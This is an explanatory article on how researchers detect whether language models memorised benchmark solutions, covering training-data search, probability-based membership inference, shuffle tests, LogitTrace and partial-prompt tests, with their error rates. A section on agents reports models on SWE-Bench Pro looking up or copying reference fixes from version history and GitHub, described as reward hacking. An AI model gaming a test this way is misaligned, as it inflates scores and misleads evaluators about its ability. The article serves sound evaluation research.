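# How to detect whether a language model memorised benchmark solutions, and how often the detectors are wrong

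## What it means to memorise a benchmark solution

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers that researchers use to compare AI models. Each *benchmark item* consists of a problem and its stored correct answer, called the *reference solution*. A model's score is usually the percentage of items it gets right. The score matters because people treat the items as a sample of a wider kind of work and use the score to predict how the model would do on similar problems that nobody has solved yet.

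The forecast holds only if the model handles the benchmark items as it would handle new ones. Language models are trained on very large collections of text, much of it copied from the public web, where many benchmarks are also available. *Contamination* is the presence of benchmark items or their solutions in a model's training data. Milder exposure can also weaken the forecast. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, compares a hypothetical model that has seen three school-maths questions of one style with one that has seen ten thousand. The first may need multi-step reasoning to answer the next such question, while the second may need little more than pattern completion. Most detectors, though, check for the severe case, in which the training data contained the test items themselves or near-copies.

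### SWE-bench, a test made of public bug fixes

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built a programming benchmark from open-source projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Users there report bugs as *issues*, and programmers propose changes to the code (*patches*) in *pull requests*. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept the 2,294 cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

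For each item, the model receives the text of the issue and the project's whole repository as it stood before the fix. It must write a patch without seeing the tests. The benchmark's software applies the patch, then runs tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, along with tests that passed both before and after it. The item counts as solved only if every test passes. The human-written fix, called the *gold patch*, is the reference solution, but a model's patch doesn't have to resemble it. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the items.

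Many of the issues were too vague or came with tests that rejected correct fixes. To address this, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 items, with three developers labelling each one, and released 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). It became a standard test for new models. Brand and Denain (2025) argued in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small to medium issues in Python repositories on its own. They also found that the issues are old and come from famous projects. Half date from 2020 or earlier, and nearly half come from the web framework Django.

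Everything in such an item is public, including the discussion of the bug and every later version of the project, which normally contains the repaired code. OpenAI warned when it released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 that the training data of models trained on internet text probably included the tasks, and it stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, as *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains.

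### Contaminated, memorised, solved from memory

People who say that a model "memorised the benchmark" may mean any of three things:

- **Contamination:** was the item in the training data?
- **Memorisation:** can the model reproduce the solution from training, without working it out?
- **Solved from memory:** did a given attempt succeed only because the model recalled the solution?

*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the field has no unified definition even of contamination, so published figures often measure different things, and their results differ.

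A model can train on a benchmark item and still be unable to reproduce it. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text that included between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum, but they fell to zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. These models had at most 344 million parameters, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so the thresholds probably don't carry over to commercial systems. But bigger models can also fail to recite text they trained on. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Meta's Llama models yield no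 distinctive text from many books that Meta had trained them on.

A model can also reproduce text that was deleted from its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a model and collected the passages it could finish word for word from the first half. They deleted those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still finished about 40% of them. Some had survived as near-duplicates that the exact-match filter missed, and others were predictable enough for a model to continue without having seen them. Removing approximate matches as well reduced the figure to about 1%, so much of the 40% depends on how one defines "in the data". SWE-bench has the same problem, because deleting the pull request from the data leaves the fix in every later release.

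A model that knows a solution does not necessarily succeed because of it. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, planted labelled test examples in the training text of BERT, an early language model. In one setup, the model was 15 points better at filling in labels it had seen than labels it had not, but gained less than one point on the actual task. Recent coding models show something similar. *E2E-SWE* (2026) tests models on building whole codebases from a specification, and measures what share of the 12-token sequences in their code also occur in the original project (a token is a word or part of a word). Three Claude models exceeded 50% overlap on 24 to 30 of 186 tasks, but high overlap was far from guaranteeing a working result.

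Remembering a detail of the solution can also determine whether a model passes, even if it doesn't recite any of the solution. In the Verified item django-14725, the hidden tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue never explicitly asks for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, while reasoning about the problem, mentioned the parameter and roughly which Django version introduced it, information that appears in the release notes. A detector that compared the model's patch with the gold patch might not flag this.

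*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between partial and full recall. Human experts revealed each Verified issue piece by piece to a model that had no access to the code, and recorded any task-specific details the model supplied that were not in the prompt. Every model showed some leakage on more than 65% of items. The figure for recall of patch lines or test details was "more than 18%". The 65% figure includes cases in which a model only named the affected file, which someone who knows Django well could often guess from the issue text.

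"Solved from memory" is the hardest of the three to establish, because it depends on whether the model would have failed had it not memorised the solution. A model might have memorised a fix and also be able to work it out. Its pass then accurately reflects its ability, even though the item is contaminated and memorised.

### Recall is different from looking the answer up

Models now usually take coding tests as *agents*, which can run commands in a terminal and sometimes use the internet. An agent that has not memorised a fix may look it up instead. The SWE-bench environments originally included each project's version history, with later changes that contained the fix, and a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, had the same leak.

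*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) reports that an AI auditor at the coding company Cursor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix, mostly from the web. When Cursor removed the version history and restricted the network, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. These figures imply that the model looked up the answer on roughly 400 tasks but passed only about 100 fewer under the restrictions. If the auditor was right, the model could have passed most of those 400 tasks without looking up the fix. Counting lookups therefore overstates how much they raised the score, and counting memorised items could mislead in the same way.

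*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. One frontier model copied reference solutions verbatim from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of them with GitHub blocked. The model may have been able to write those 237 fixes itself, or it may have remembered some of them. Blocking the network cannot show which, and the paper states that its protocol stops retrieval during the test but does not address memorisation during training. Recall may also leave no trace in the transcript, whereas lookup leaves a command.

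### Why a matching patch proves little

A model's patch can match the gold patch even if the model never saw the fix, so comparing the two, which is the obvious test for recall, can give false positives. In the Verified item django-11099, the reported bug is that Django accepts usernames ending in a line break. The gold patch replaces `$` with `\Z` in two patterns, because in Python `$` also matches just before a final line break and `\Z` does not. A competent programmer who had never seen the fix would quite likely write the same two lines.

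Short fixes are common. Brand and Denain report that 39% of Verified items are tasks of under 15 minutes, with gold patches that change five lines on average. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted about 17 changed lines on average in its own sample. Apart from length, the nature of some bugs leaves little choice about the repair. *DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' fixes to bugs in distributed systems, which are programs that run across several machines. Of 53 patches that came very close to the real fix, 47 were for six bugs of this kind.

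One remedy is to ask what a model without the exposure would have written. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, took a model before and after a late stage of training and had both versions complete Python functions from that stage's data. The later version produced near-verbatim copies 1.6% of the time, which looks like memorisation until one sees that the earlier version managed 1.2%. (The earlier version may have met similar code elsewhere, so the 1.2% isn't all honest work either.)

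Some of the overlap may well be recall. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that about 25% of agents' patches for publicly known security bugs closely matched the developers' own, and it treats such matches as likely memorisation. Its benchmark moves old bugs into newer versions of the code and alters the lines around the fix, so that an agent cannot pass by repeating the old patch verbatim. Similarity alone cannot show which matching patches the agents recalled and which they worked out.

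Researchers have workable rules for when a match in prose is convincing evidence of memorisation. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) treats an exact match of 50 tokens as extraordinarily unlikely without memorisation. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) adds that the text should be hard to predict and the prompt short, so that the model cannot be copying from it. A five-line bug fix tends to fail these conditions because the prompt includes the issue and the surrounding code, which determine most of the fix. Arbitrary details, such as the wording of a comment, are better evidence. The AI judge in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview therefore discounts overlap that any competent solver would produce.

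Low overlap doesn't rule out memorisation either. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that passing solutions to its tasks looked unlike the gold patches. It took this as a sign against verbatim recall but acknowledged that contamination was still possible. Meeus and colleagues support that caution with their finding that, for between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions they tested, only the version of the model trained on them produced code that behaved the same but was worded differently.

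### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector *flags* an item or an attempt when it classifies it as looking memorised. Any detector will therefore miss some memorised items and flag some that were not memorised. Suppose a model has memorised 20 of a benchmark's 100 items, and a detector flags 12 of those 20 and 4 of the other 80. The detector has missed 8 memorised items and wrongly flagged 4 others.

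| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Not memorised | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of memorised cases that the detector flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of non-memorised cases that it flags, here 4 of 80, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here 12 of 16, or 75%.

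Precision depends on how common memorisation is. If the model had memorised only 5 of the 100 items, the same detector would catch about 3 and wrongly flag about 5 of the other 95, so its precision would drop below 40%.

Most detectors give each item a score and flag it if the score exceeds a *threshold*. Lowering the threshold catches more memorised items but also flags more that were not memorised, so a sensitivity figure means little without its false-positive rate. For example, Meeus and colleagues report that an AI judge deciding whether two pieces of code behave alike reached 68% sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate.

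The row labelled "memorised" could also mean either items the model can reproduce or items it solved from memory. A detector could identify every item the model can reproduce and still be badly wrong about which ones the model solved from memory.

### What each method needs access to

A direct search for contamination requires the training data, which developers of commercial models rarely release. Other methods use a model's probabilities for each possible next token to check whether it gives an item's exact wording an unusually high probability. Anyone can compute these token probabilities for a model with public weights, but commercial services often withhold them. Outsiders studying a commercial model therefore often have only its outputs and must infer contamination from its behaviour. They can ask the model to complete part of an item, question it about the solution, have an AI judge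 inspect its attempts, or test it on rewritten and new problems.

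## Search the training data and read the model's probabilities

Auditors who have the training data usually split each benchmark item into *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, and check whether any of them appear in the data. OpenAI used n-grams in 2020 to separate clean from contaminated benchmark questions for GPT-3, and many developers have since done the same, as Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues note in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024).

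Short n-grams match text that has nothing to do with the benchmark. The seven-word phrase "Express your answer as a common fraction", which ends many competition problems, appears 6,519 times in the training data of the open model OLMo 2, according to Anand (2026) in *How Much Is Left Matters*. The problem is worse for code. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) measured what share of the seven-word sequences in documents outside a model's training data also occurred in that data. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia articles and 76.9% for code from GitHub.

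Long windows miss altered copies, because a single changed word or renamed variable breaks the match. There is no correct length, so Anand searched for problems from MATH-500 (a subset of MATH) with both 15-word and 25-word windows. In SWE-bench, an issue's text is often long enough to contain a distinctive window, but a five-line fix may not be. A search for the fix will also find later releases of the project, which contain the repaired code but don't connect it to the bug report.

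Scanning trillions of words for every query would take far too long, so researchers build an index first. Infini-gram, a search tool released in 2024, uses a *suffix array*, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that runs from that position to the end. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list. The software counts them by repeatedly halving the list to find the first and last occurrence, which takes about 40 halvings each for a trillion tokens. The phrase can be any length, so an auditor can try several lengths without rebuilding the index.

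All this requires a released and indexed corpus. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) reports that none of the top ten models on a public leaderboard had disclosed its training data. Even an open model's data may not be indexed. Anand had to search the data of Olmo 3's predecessor because nobody had indexed Olmo 3's at the time.

Paraphrases and translations escape n-gram search because they share few or no long runs of words with the original, but they can still raise scores substantially. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which Yang and colleagues added reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, to Llama 2's training data. Accuracy rose from around 50% to nearly 89%. An auditor can use another language model to look for passages with the same meaning, but must then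 decide how similar two texts have to be to count as the same item. Fu and colleagues also mention hard-to-trace sources, such as users' conversations with a chatbot and text written by another model that had seen the items.

### Scoring an item by its probabilities

An auditor without the training data can turn to the model's token probabilities. Researchers call this *membership inference*, because it tries to infer whether a text was a member of the training set. The auditor feeds the item to the model and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The simplest score is the average of their logarithms:

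$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here n is the number of tokens and $x_i$ is the i-th token. The score is never positive, and the closer it is to zero, the more predictable the text. Many papers instead report its negative, called the *loss*, or the exponential of the loss, called *perplexity*.

Simple text scores well whether or not the model trained on it. One correction for this subtracts the text's score under a second model, which is assumed not to have trained on it. Another divides the loss by the text's compressed size, and a third compares the item's score with the scores of slightly altered copies.

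*Min-K% probability*, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, averages over only the K% of tokens that the model found least likely:

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where S is the set of those tokens. The idea is that unseen text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while text from training contains fewer. Suppose text A has eight tokens with probability 0.6 and two with 0.3, and text B has eight with 0.95 and two with 0.05. Their average log-probabilities are nearly the same, −0.65 and −0.64. With K = 20, Min-K% uses only the two least likely tokens and gives −1.20 for A and −3.00 for B, so it ranks A as the likelier training text.

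### How often these scores are right

Researchers usually grade such scores by *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen training text gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Min-K% and similar methods scored above 0.7 in early tests. Duan and colleagues then tested five detectors on the Pythia models, whose training data is public, and drew the seen and unseen texts from the same sources. No detector scored above 0.6 except on GitHub code. Min-K% scored 0.52 on Wikipedia text with the largest model.

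Duan and colleagues could restore the good results by changing the unseen texts. When they used Wikipedia articles written in August 2023 or later, while the training articles dated from before March 2020, Min-K% rose to 0.72 and the method with a second model rose from 0.58 to 0.80. The detectors were largely distinguishing old text from new. Duan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the earlier experiments exactly, so they left open whether dates explain all of the earlier success. This is a problem for benchmark audits, where the natural comparison is with *known-clean items*, which the model cannot have seen, usually because they appeared after its training data ended. A likelihood detector may separate these items from the benchmark merely because they are newer.

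Duan and colleagues give two reasons for the weak results. The first is that large models are typically trained on each document about once, among billions of others, which leaves little trace. The detectors did better on models that had made several passes over their data. The second reason is that unseen documents share many phrases with training documents, which makes the two harder to tell apart.
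Replacing one token of a training text with a random one was also enough to stop the average-loss detector from flagging it, even at a threshold that flagged 10% of unseen texts.

Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on contamination detection and identified eight assumptions behind the methods, such as that seen text always has a higher probability than unseen text. Six can fail, and the other two remain unconfirmed because they depend on conditions that made them hard to test. In their own experiments, detectors performed close to chance on pretraining data, the general collection that a model learns from first. Results were mixed on fine-tuning data, the smaller set used later to specialise a model. Perplexity reached an AUC of 0.99 on one medical data set, but no detector did better than 0.60 on another that the same model had also trained on.

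Later work has improved on this only modestly. *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2024) found that most methods did not beat simple baselines by a statistically significant margin, and that choosing a threshold was a separate, neglected problem. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) tested one of the strongest known methods on models of up to a billion parameters. This method requires training many comparison models. It worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. At 0.7, a detector still ranks three in ten pairs of training and non-training texts in the wrong order.

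Contamination is even harder to detect in models trained to reason at length before answering. Anand reports that Wang and colleagues found detectors performed near chance when models were contaminated through fine-tuning on worked reasoning, and that a short stage of reinforcement learning could hide contamination from earlier fine-tuning.

### Testing the order of a whole benchmark

*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference works on language models only if the auditor pools evidence from many documents. A benchmark suits this approach because it contains hundreds or thousands of items, which usually circulate in one file and a fixed order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that relies on that order.

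The auditor joins all the items into one long text in their published order and computes its log-probability under the model, then does the same for m randomly shuffled copies. If k of the shuffled copies come out more probable than the published order, the result is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{m+1}$$

A small p means that the model favours the published order more than chance would explain.

The test controls its false-positive rate because the comparison texts contain exactly the same items as the published file. If the file's order is arbitrary and the model never trained on it, the published order is equally likely to land at any rank among the m + 1 versions. With 99 shuffles, it comes first by chance one time in a hundred, so an auditor who flags only at p ≤ 0.01 will wrongly flag a clean model 1% of the time, however easy or old the items are. Min-K% has no such guarantee, because its threshold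 has to be set using examples that may differ from the benchmark in ways besides whether the model trained on them.

This version can never give a p below 1/(m + 1), so strong evidence requires a huge number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore split the benchmark into consecutive blocks, 50 in their main experiments, and shuffled the items within each block. For block i they computed

$$s_i = \log p(\text{published order}) - \text{mean of } \log p(\text{shuffled orders})$$

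A t-test then checks whether the $s_i$ are positive on average. This version's false-positive guarantee is approximate and improves with more data.

To measure sensitivity, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on text that included ten test sets, each appearing between 1 and 100 times. The test missed all three sets that appeared once but caught all seven that appeared ten times or more, with p-values of about one in fifty billion or lower. In a second experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

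They then tested several public models, including LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. Mistral had a p-value of 0.001 on ARC-Easy, a science benchmark, but with so many tests, one result that low could well be chance.

The guarantee also fails if the published order isn't arbitrary. MMLU consists of 57 test files, and on 14 of them the test flagged a model that could not have trained on MMLU, either GPT-2, which is older than the benchmark, or a model trained only on biomedical papers. Oren and colleagues suspect that those files have some natural order. SWE-bench could have the same problem if its items are sorted by project name and pull-request number. More importantly, a model that learned the fixes from GitHub, the most likely route, never saw them in the benchmark's order, so the test would miss it. The test also gives a single result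 for the whole benchmark, which doesn't show which items to distrust.

### LogitTrace looks inside the model

LogitTrace, by He and colleagues, tests single items by looking at how the answer forms inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one produces token probabilities. LogitTrace applies the model's output step to every layer, which gives provisional probabilities at each depth. The method works on maths problems with numerical answers, so it keeps only the probabilities of the digits 0 to 9 at the point where the answer begins. For each layer it records 24 numbers: those ten probabilities, how spread out they are, the largest of them, and how much each of these changed from the layer before. A small neural network then learns to classify the resulting pattern as contaminated or clean. The researchers expect a model to settle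 on a memorised answer in earlier layers than an answer it has to work out.

On problems in their original wording, LogitTrace flagged between 87.5% and 95.7% of the contaminated items across four open models, with false-positive rates from 5.6% to 14.8%. Its advantage appeared when He and colleagues altered the problems. For one of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B, the results were:

| Version of the problems | LogitTrace: contaminated items flagged | LogitTrace: clean items flagged | Perplexity: contaminated items flagged | Perplexity: clean items flagged |
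|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.6% | 5.6% | 87.6% | 1.1% |
| Reworded | 63.1% | 2.2% | 29.2% | 0.4% |
| Translated into French | 20.0% | 1.5% | 10.8% | 0.7% |
| Lightly edited | 60.1% | 1.5% | 19.0% | 0.0% |

These figures depend on labels that nobody could check against training data. He and colleagues labelled an item as contaminated if the model could complete its text exactly. They took these items from MATH-500 and the AIME mathematics competitions of 1983 to 2024, and the clean items from other collections, including AIME 2025. The classifier may therefore have learned a difference between the collections, much as Min-K% responded to differences in date. The paper describes all the clean collections as newer than the models, but one of them, Minerva Math, dates from 2022.

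In a second experiment, He and colleagues avoided this difficulty by testing the same set of problems before and after fine-tuning a model on them for 32 passes. The detector, which they left unchanged, flagged 2.2% of the problems before fine-tuning and up to 45.1% afterwards, so it does respond to exposure. But the fine-tuned model could complete 78.5% of the problems word for word, so at least a third of the set was memorised but not flagged.

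LogitTrace needs access to the model's internal layers, so it can't be used on commercial models. Because it tracks digits, it would also need a redesign to work on code patches.

### Exposure does not guarantee a higher score

Researchers measure how much contamination raises scores by planting test items in a model's training data, then comparing its score on those items with a clean model's score or with its own score on items they held back.

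Bordt and colleagues trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters on text that contained questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. With the training text fixed at 7 billion tokens, four copies of a question raised accuracy by 5 percentage points in the smallest model and by 20 in the largest. Training on more text reduced the gain. A 2022 study recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, known as the *Chinchilla* amount, as the best use of a fixed computing budget. Twelve copies raised the smallest model's accuracy by 18 points when it was trained on twice the Chinchilla amount, but had no measurable effect at 15 times that amount. Developers now routinely train on far more text than the Chinchilla amount, and Llama 3 70B received more than ten times as much.

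This happened because the models forgot the planted questions. When the researchers planted them in one early stretch of training, the accuracy advantage peaked and then faded. After further training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of fresh text, even 144 copies made no difference to accuracy. Some of the effect persisted when the researchers repeated old text instead of using fresh text. They found a similar decline in OLMo-7B, a larger model. Planting four copies of four benchmarks raised its accuracy by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training.

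Part of the explanation is *weight decay*, a standard setting that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every training step. If the learning rate at step i is $\gamma_i$ and the decay setting is $\lambda$, then by step $t_2$ an update made at step $t_1$ has shrunk to this fraction of its original size:

$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1-\gamma_i\lambda)$$

Bordt and colleagues calculated that this fraction falls to about zero for the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training and the first 10% of Llama 3 405B's, and inferred that both models have probably forgotten the data from those stages. Forgetting was weakest when copies were spread evenly through training, which also gave the largest gains. Copies of a popular benchmark scattered across the web probably reach a model in roughly this way, so the experiments with a single early burst may overstate how easily models forget.

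All of those questions were multiple-choice, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues studied written solutions. Training on a single copy of MATH made the test problems more predictable to almost all of their models than they estimated any amount of clean training could. Yet scores barely changed until the training data included far more copies, so a detector based on probabilities could have flagged models whose scores had not benefited from the exposure. Commercial models would probably show a weaker signal, because one copy of MATH made up about 0.2% of the smallest model's training text but would be about one part in seven million of a ten-trillion-token corpus.

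Gains from memorised solutions also shrank when models picked tokens more randomly. A setting called *temperature* controls this randomness. At 1,000 copies, raising it from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of up to 40, down to the level of clean models, while lightly contaminated models lost only about half. The drop was larger for long solutions, because one wrong token can lead the model away from the memorised text. Comparing scores at different temperatures might therefore be an easy way to detect recall, but the models in the experiment were too small to solve the problems without memorisation, and a capable model might behave differently.

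Forgetting during pretraining may not be permanent. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four open models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on another 25 billion tokens, with five copies of two test sets, GSM8K (school maths) and MBPP (short Python programs), planted near the start. The contaminated models' advantage over clean ones jumped at first but had nearly vanished by the end. They then gave contaminated and clean models the same *post-training* (the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable one), which contained no test items. In most cases the contaminated models then scored more than 2 points higher, and the largest gap was about 4 points.

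Those gaps are small for tests of this size. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, and for a model that gets between 30% and 70% of them right, the formula that Kocyigit and Yildirim use gives a margin of error of roughly 3.5 to 3.8 points on the difference. The formula doesn't account for both models answering the same questions, so the real margin is probably narrower, but it also leaves out variation between training runs, which would widen it. The pattern across models is more persuasive than any single gap. If it holds for larger models, we can infer little about the finished model from a clean result right after pretraining.

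The type of post-training also mattered. After fine-tuning on worked examples, the contaminated models were ahead only on the tests they had seen. After reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, they were also somewhat ahead on similar tests that were not in the planted data, so part of their advantage was real skill. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that the planted items were good training material, in exactly the format of the later test. Together with Wang and colleagues' finding, this means reinforcement learning can bring back the benefit of contamination while removing the traces that detectors look for.

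## Give the model part of a problem and see whether it completes the rest

A tester who can see only a model's outputs can give the model the first part of a benchmark item and check whether it writes the rest. This *partial-prompt test* is easy to run, and its results are easy to understand. If a model is given half of a competition problem and completes it word for word, it was probably trained on that problem.

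The tester cuts the item after 40%, 60% or 80% of its words and gives the model the first part, the *prefix*, as raw text, without the special markers that chat systems normally add to prompt a reply. The model then tends to continue the text as it would an unfinished document. It uses *greedy decoding*, always picking the most probable next token rather than sampling at random. The tester compares the continuation with the true remainder, using one of two scores.

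*Exact match* counts a success only if the model's continuation begins with the entire rest of the problem. Both texts are normalised first, which typically removes differences such as spacing and capitalisation.

*ROUGE-L* gives partial credit. It looks for the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, the continuation has c words and the remainder has r words, then

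$$P = \frac{L}{c}, \qquad R = \frac{L}{r}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Anand cuts the continuation to the length of the remainder, so c equals r and the score is L/r. Anand flags any score of 0.75 or more.

Take this invented problem of 20 words: "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70 rolls. How many rolls does she have left?" A 60% prefix ends at "sells 70" and leaves eight words. Three possible continuations score as follows:

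| Continuation | L | ROUGE-L | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| rolls. How many rolls does she have left? | 8 | 1.00 | Yes |
| rolls. How many rolls does he have left? | 7 | 0.875 | No |
| rolls. How many are left at closing time? | 4 | 0.50 | No |

ROUGE-L flags the second continuation. But a model that had never seen the problem could easily write it, and with a little luck would get all eight words right, because the prefix leaves few other questions to ask. Most of this test's errors come from predictable endings like this one.

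### Where the test came from

Privacy researchers use the same procedure, which they call *discoverable extraction*, to find out what personal or copyrighted text a model can reproduce. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues describe it as the most common method and note that it gives only a yes-or-no answer from a single query.

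Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, applied a version of this test to benchmarks. Their first prompt named the dataset, quoted the start of an item and asked the model to finish it exactly as in the dataset. A second prompt asked for a completion without naming the dataset. They sampled ten items from each split of a dataset and classed the split as contaminated if naming the dataset made the completions significantly closer to the originals. In a variant, GPT-4 judged the ten completions instead, and one exact match or two near-exact matches were enough to class the split as contaminated.

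GPT-4's verdicts agreed with two human experts in 27 of 28 cases, while the ROUGE-L version agreed in 20. The experts were also judging completions without access to the training data, so their agreement shows that GPT-4 can recognise a match, but not that a match means contamination. Golchin and Surdeanu also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets and then obtained at least one exact match from each. This is better evidence that the test can detect exposure, but it doesn't measure false positives.

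One of Golchin and Surdeanu's examples comes from WNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The first text in this pair describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and ends with "It waited at the top." When the prompt named WNLI, GPT-4 wrote "The cat waited at the top", which matched the dataset exactly. Without the name, its answer was longer. The researchers argue that only contamination can explain such an improvement. But WNLI items often just replace a pronoun with a noun, so a model that had learned the dataset's style might have written the same sentence without having seen this item.

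In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 31 models continue raw text from GSM8K and MATH without instructions. They chose five random points in each item and checked whether the model could predict the next five or ten tokens from each. In the five-token test, Qwen-1.8B predicted all five fragments exactly in 223 items from GSM8K's training set and 25 from MATH's test set. To allow for altered copies, Xu and colleagues also accepted fragments with a ROUGE-L above 0.75, which seems to be where the usual threshold comes from. They required all five fragments to pass, whereas later testers apply the threshold once, to the whole remainder of the item. A short remainder can pass more easily by luck.

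Their experiment also failed to detect that Aquila2-34B's training data had accidentally included the entire GSM8K test set. The model kept writing "The answer is" where the benchmark marks the answer with a row of hash signs, so the fragments it produced did not match the benchmark's. Its developers had probably reformatted the data before training.

### Qwen2.5 and the surprising gains from random rewards

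The test became prominent because of puzzling results in reinforcement learning. For mathematics, a program usually gives the model a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In 2025, several teams reported that training with few or no correct answers greatly improved the MATH-500 scores of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. Some found that scores rose even when the rewards were random or given for wrong answers. The same training did little for Meta's Llama 3.1.

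Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, considered two explanations for why even poor training helped Qwen2.5. The model might have memorised the benchmark, so that almost any training would bring the answers out, or it might be so good at mathematics that it could benefit from poor training. They ran the partial-prompt test on six sets of problems, five of which are shown here. The figures are exact-match rates when the model was given the first 60% of each problem.

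| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (school competition) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two sets appeared after the Qwen2.5 models. Even when given just the first 40% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 39.2% of MATH-500. Predictable endings can't plausibly explain such a large gap between models and between old and new problems.

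Wu and colleagues also checked whether the model's continuation of a partial problem contained the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of MATH-500 correctly when given the first 60% of each problem, compared with 72.2% when given the whole problem. On AMC, it scored 43.4% with only the first 40% of the text and 53.0% with all of it.

They contrast the 53.6% with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and with 2.0% for Qwen on LiveMathBench. Neither comparison is very informative, because Llama scored only 1.6% on complete MATH-500 problems and Qwen scored only 7.0% on complete LiveMathBench problems. The instruction-tuned version of Llama is a fairer comparison. Its score fell from 43.6% with complete problems to 15.0% with partial ones, so it kept about a third of its score, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three quarters.

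To test whether Qwen's gains from random rewards on MATH-500 came from memorisation, Wu and colleagues generated RandomCalculation, a set of arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps that no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 700 five-step and 700 ten-step problems. Rewarding correct answers improved performance steadily. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. The researchers concluded that the MATH-500 gains came from retrieving memorised answers.

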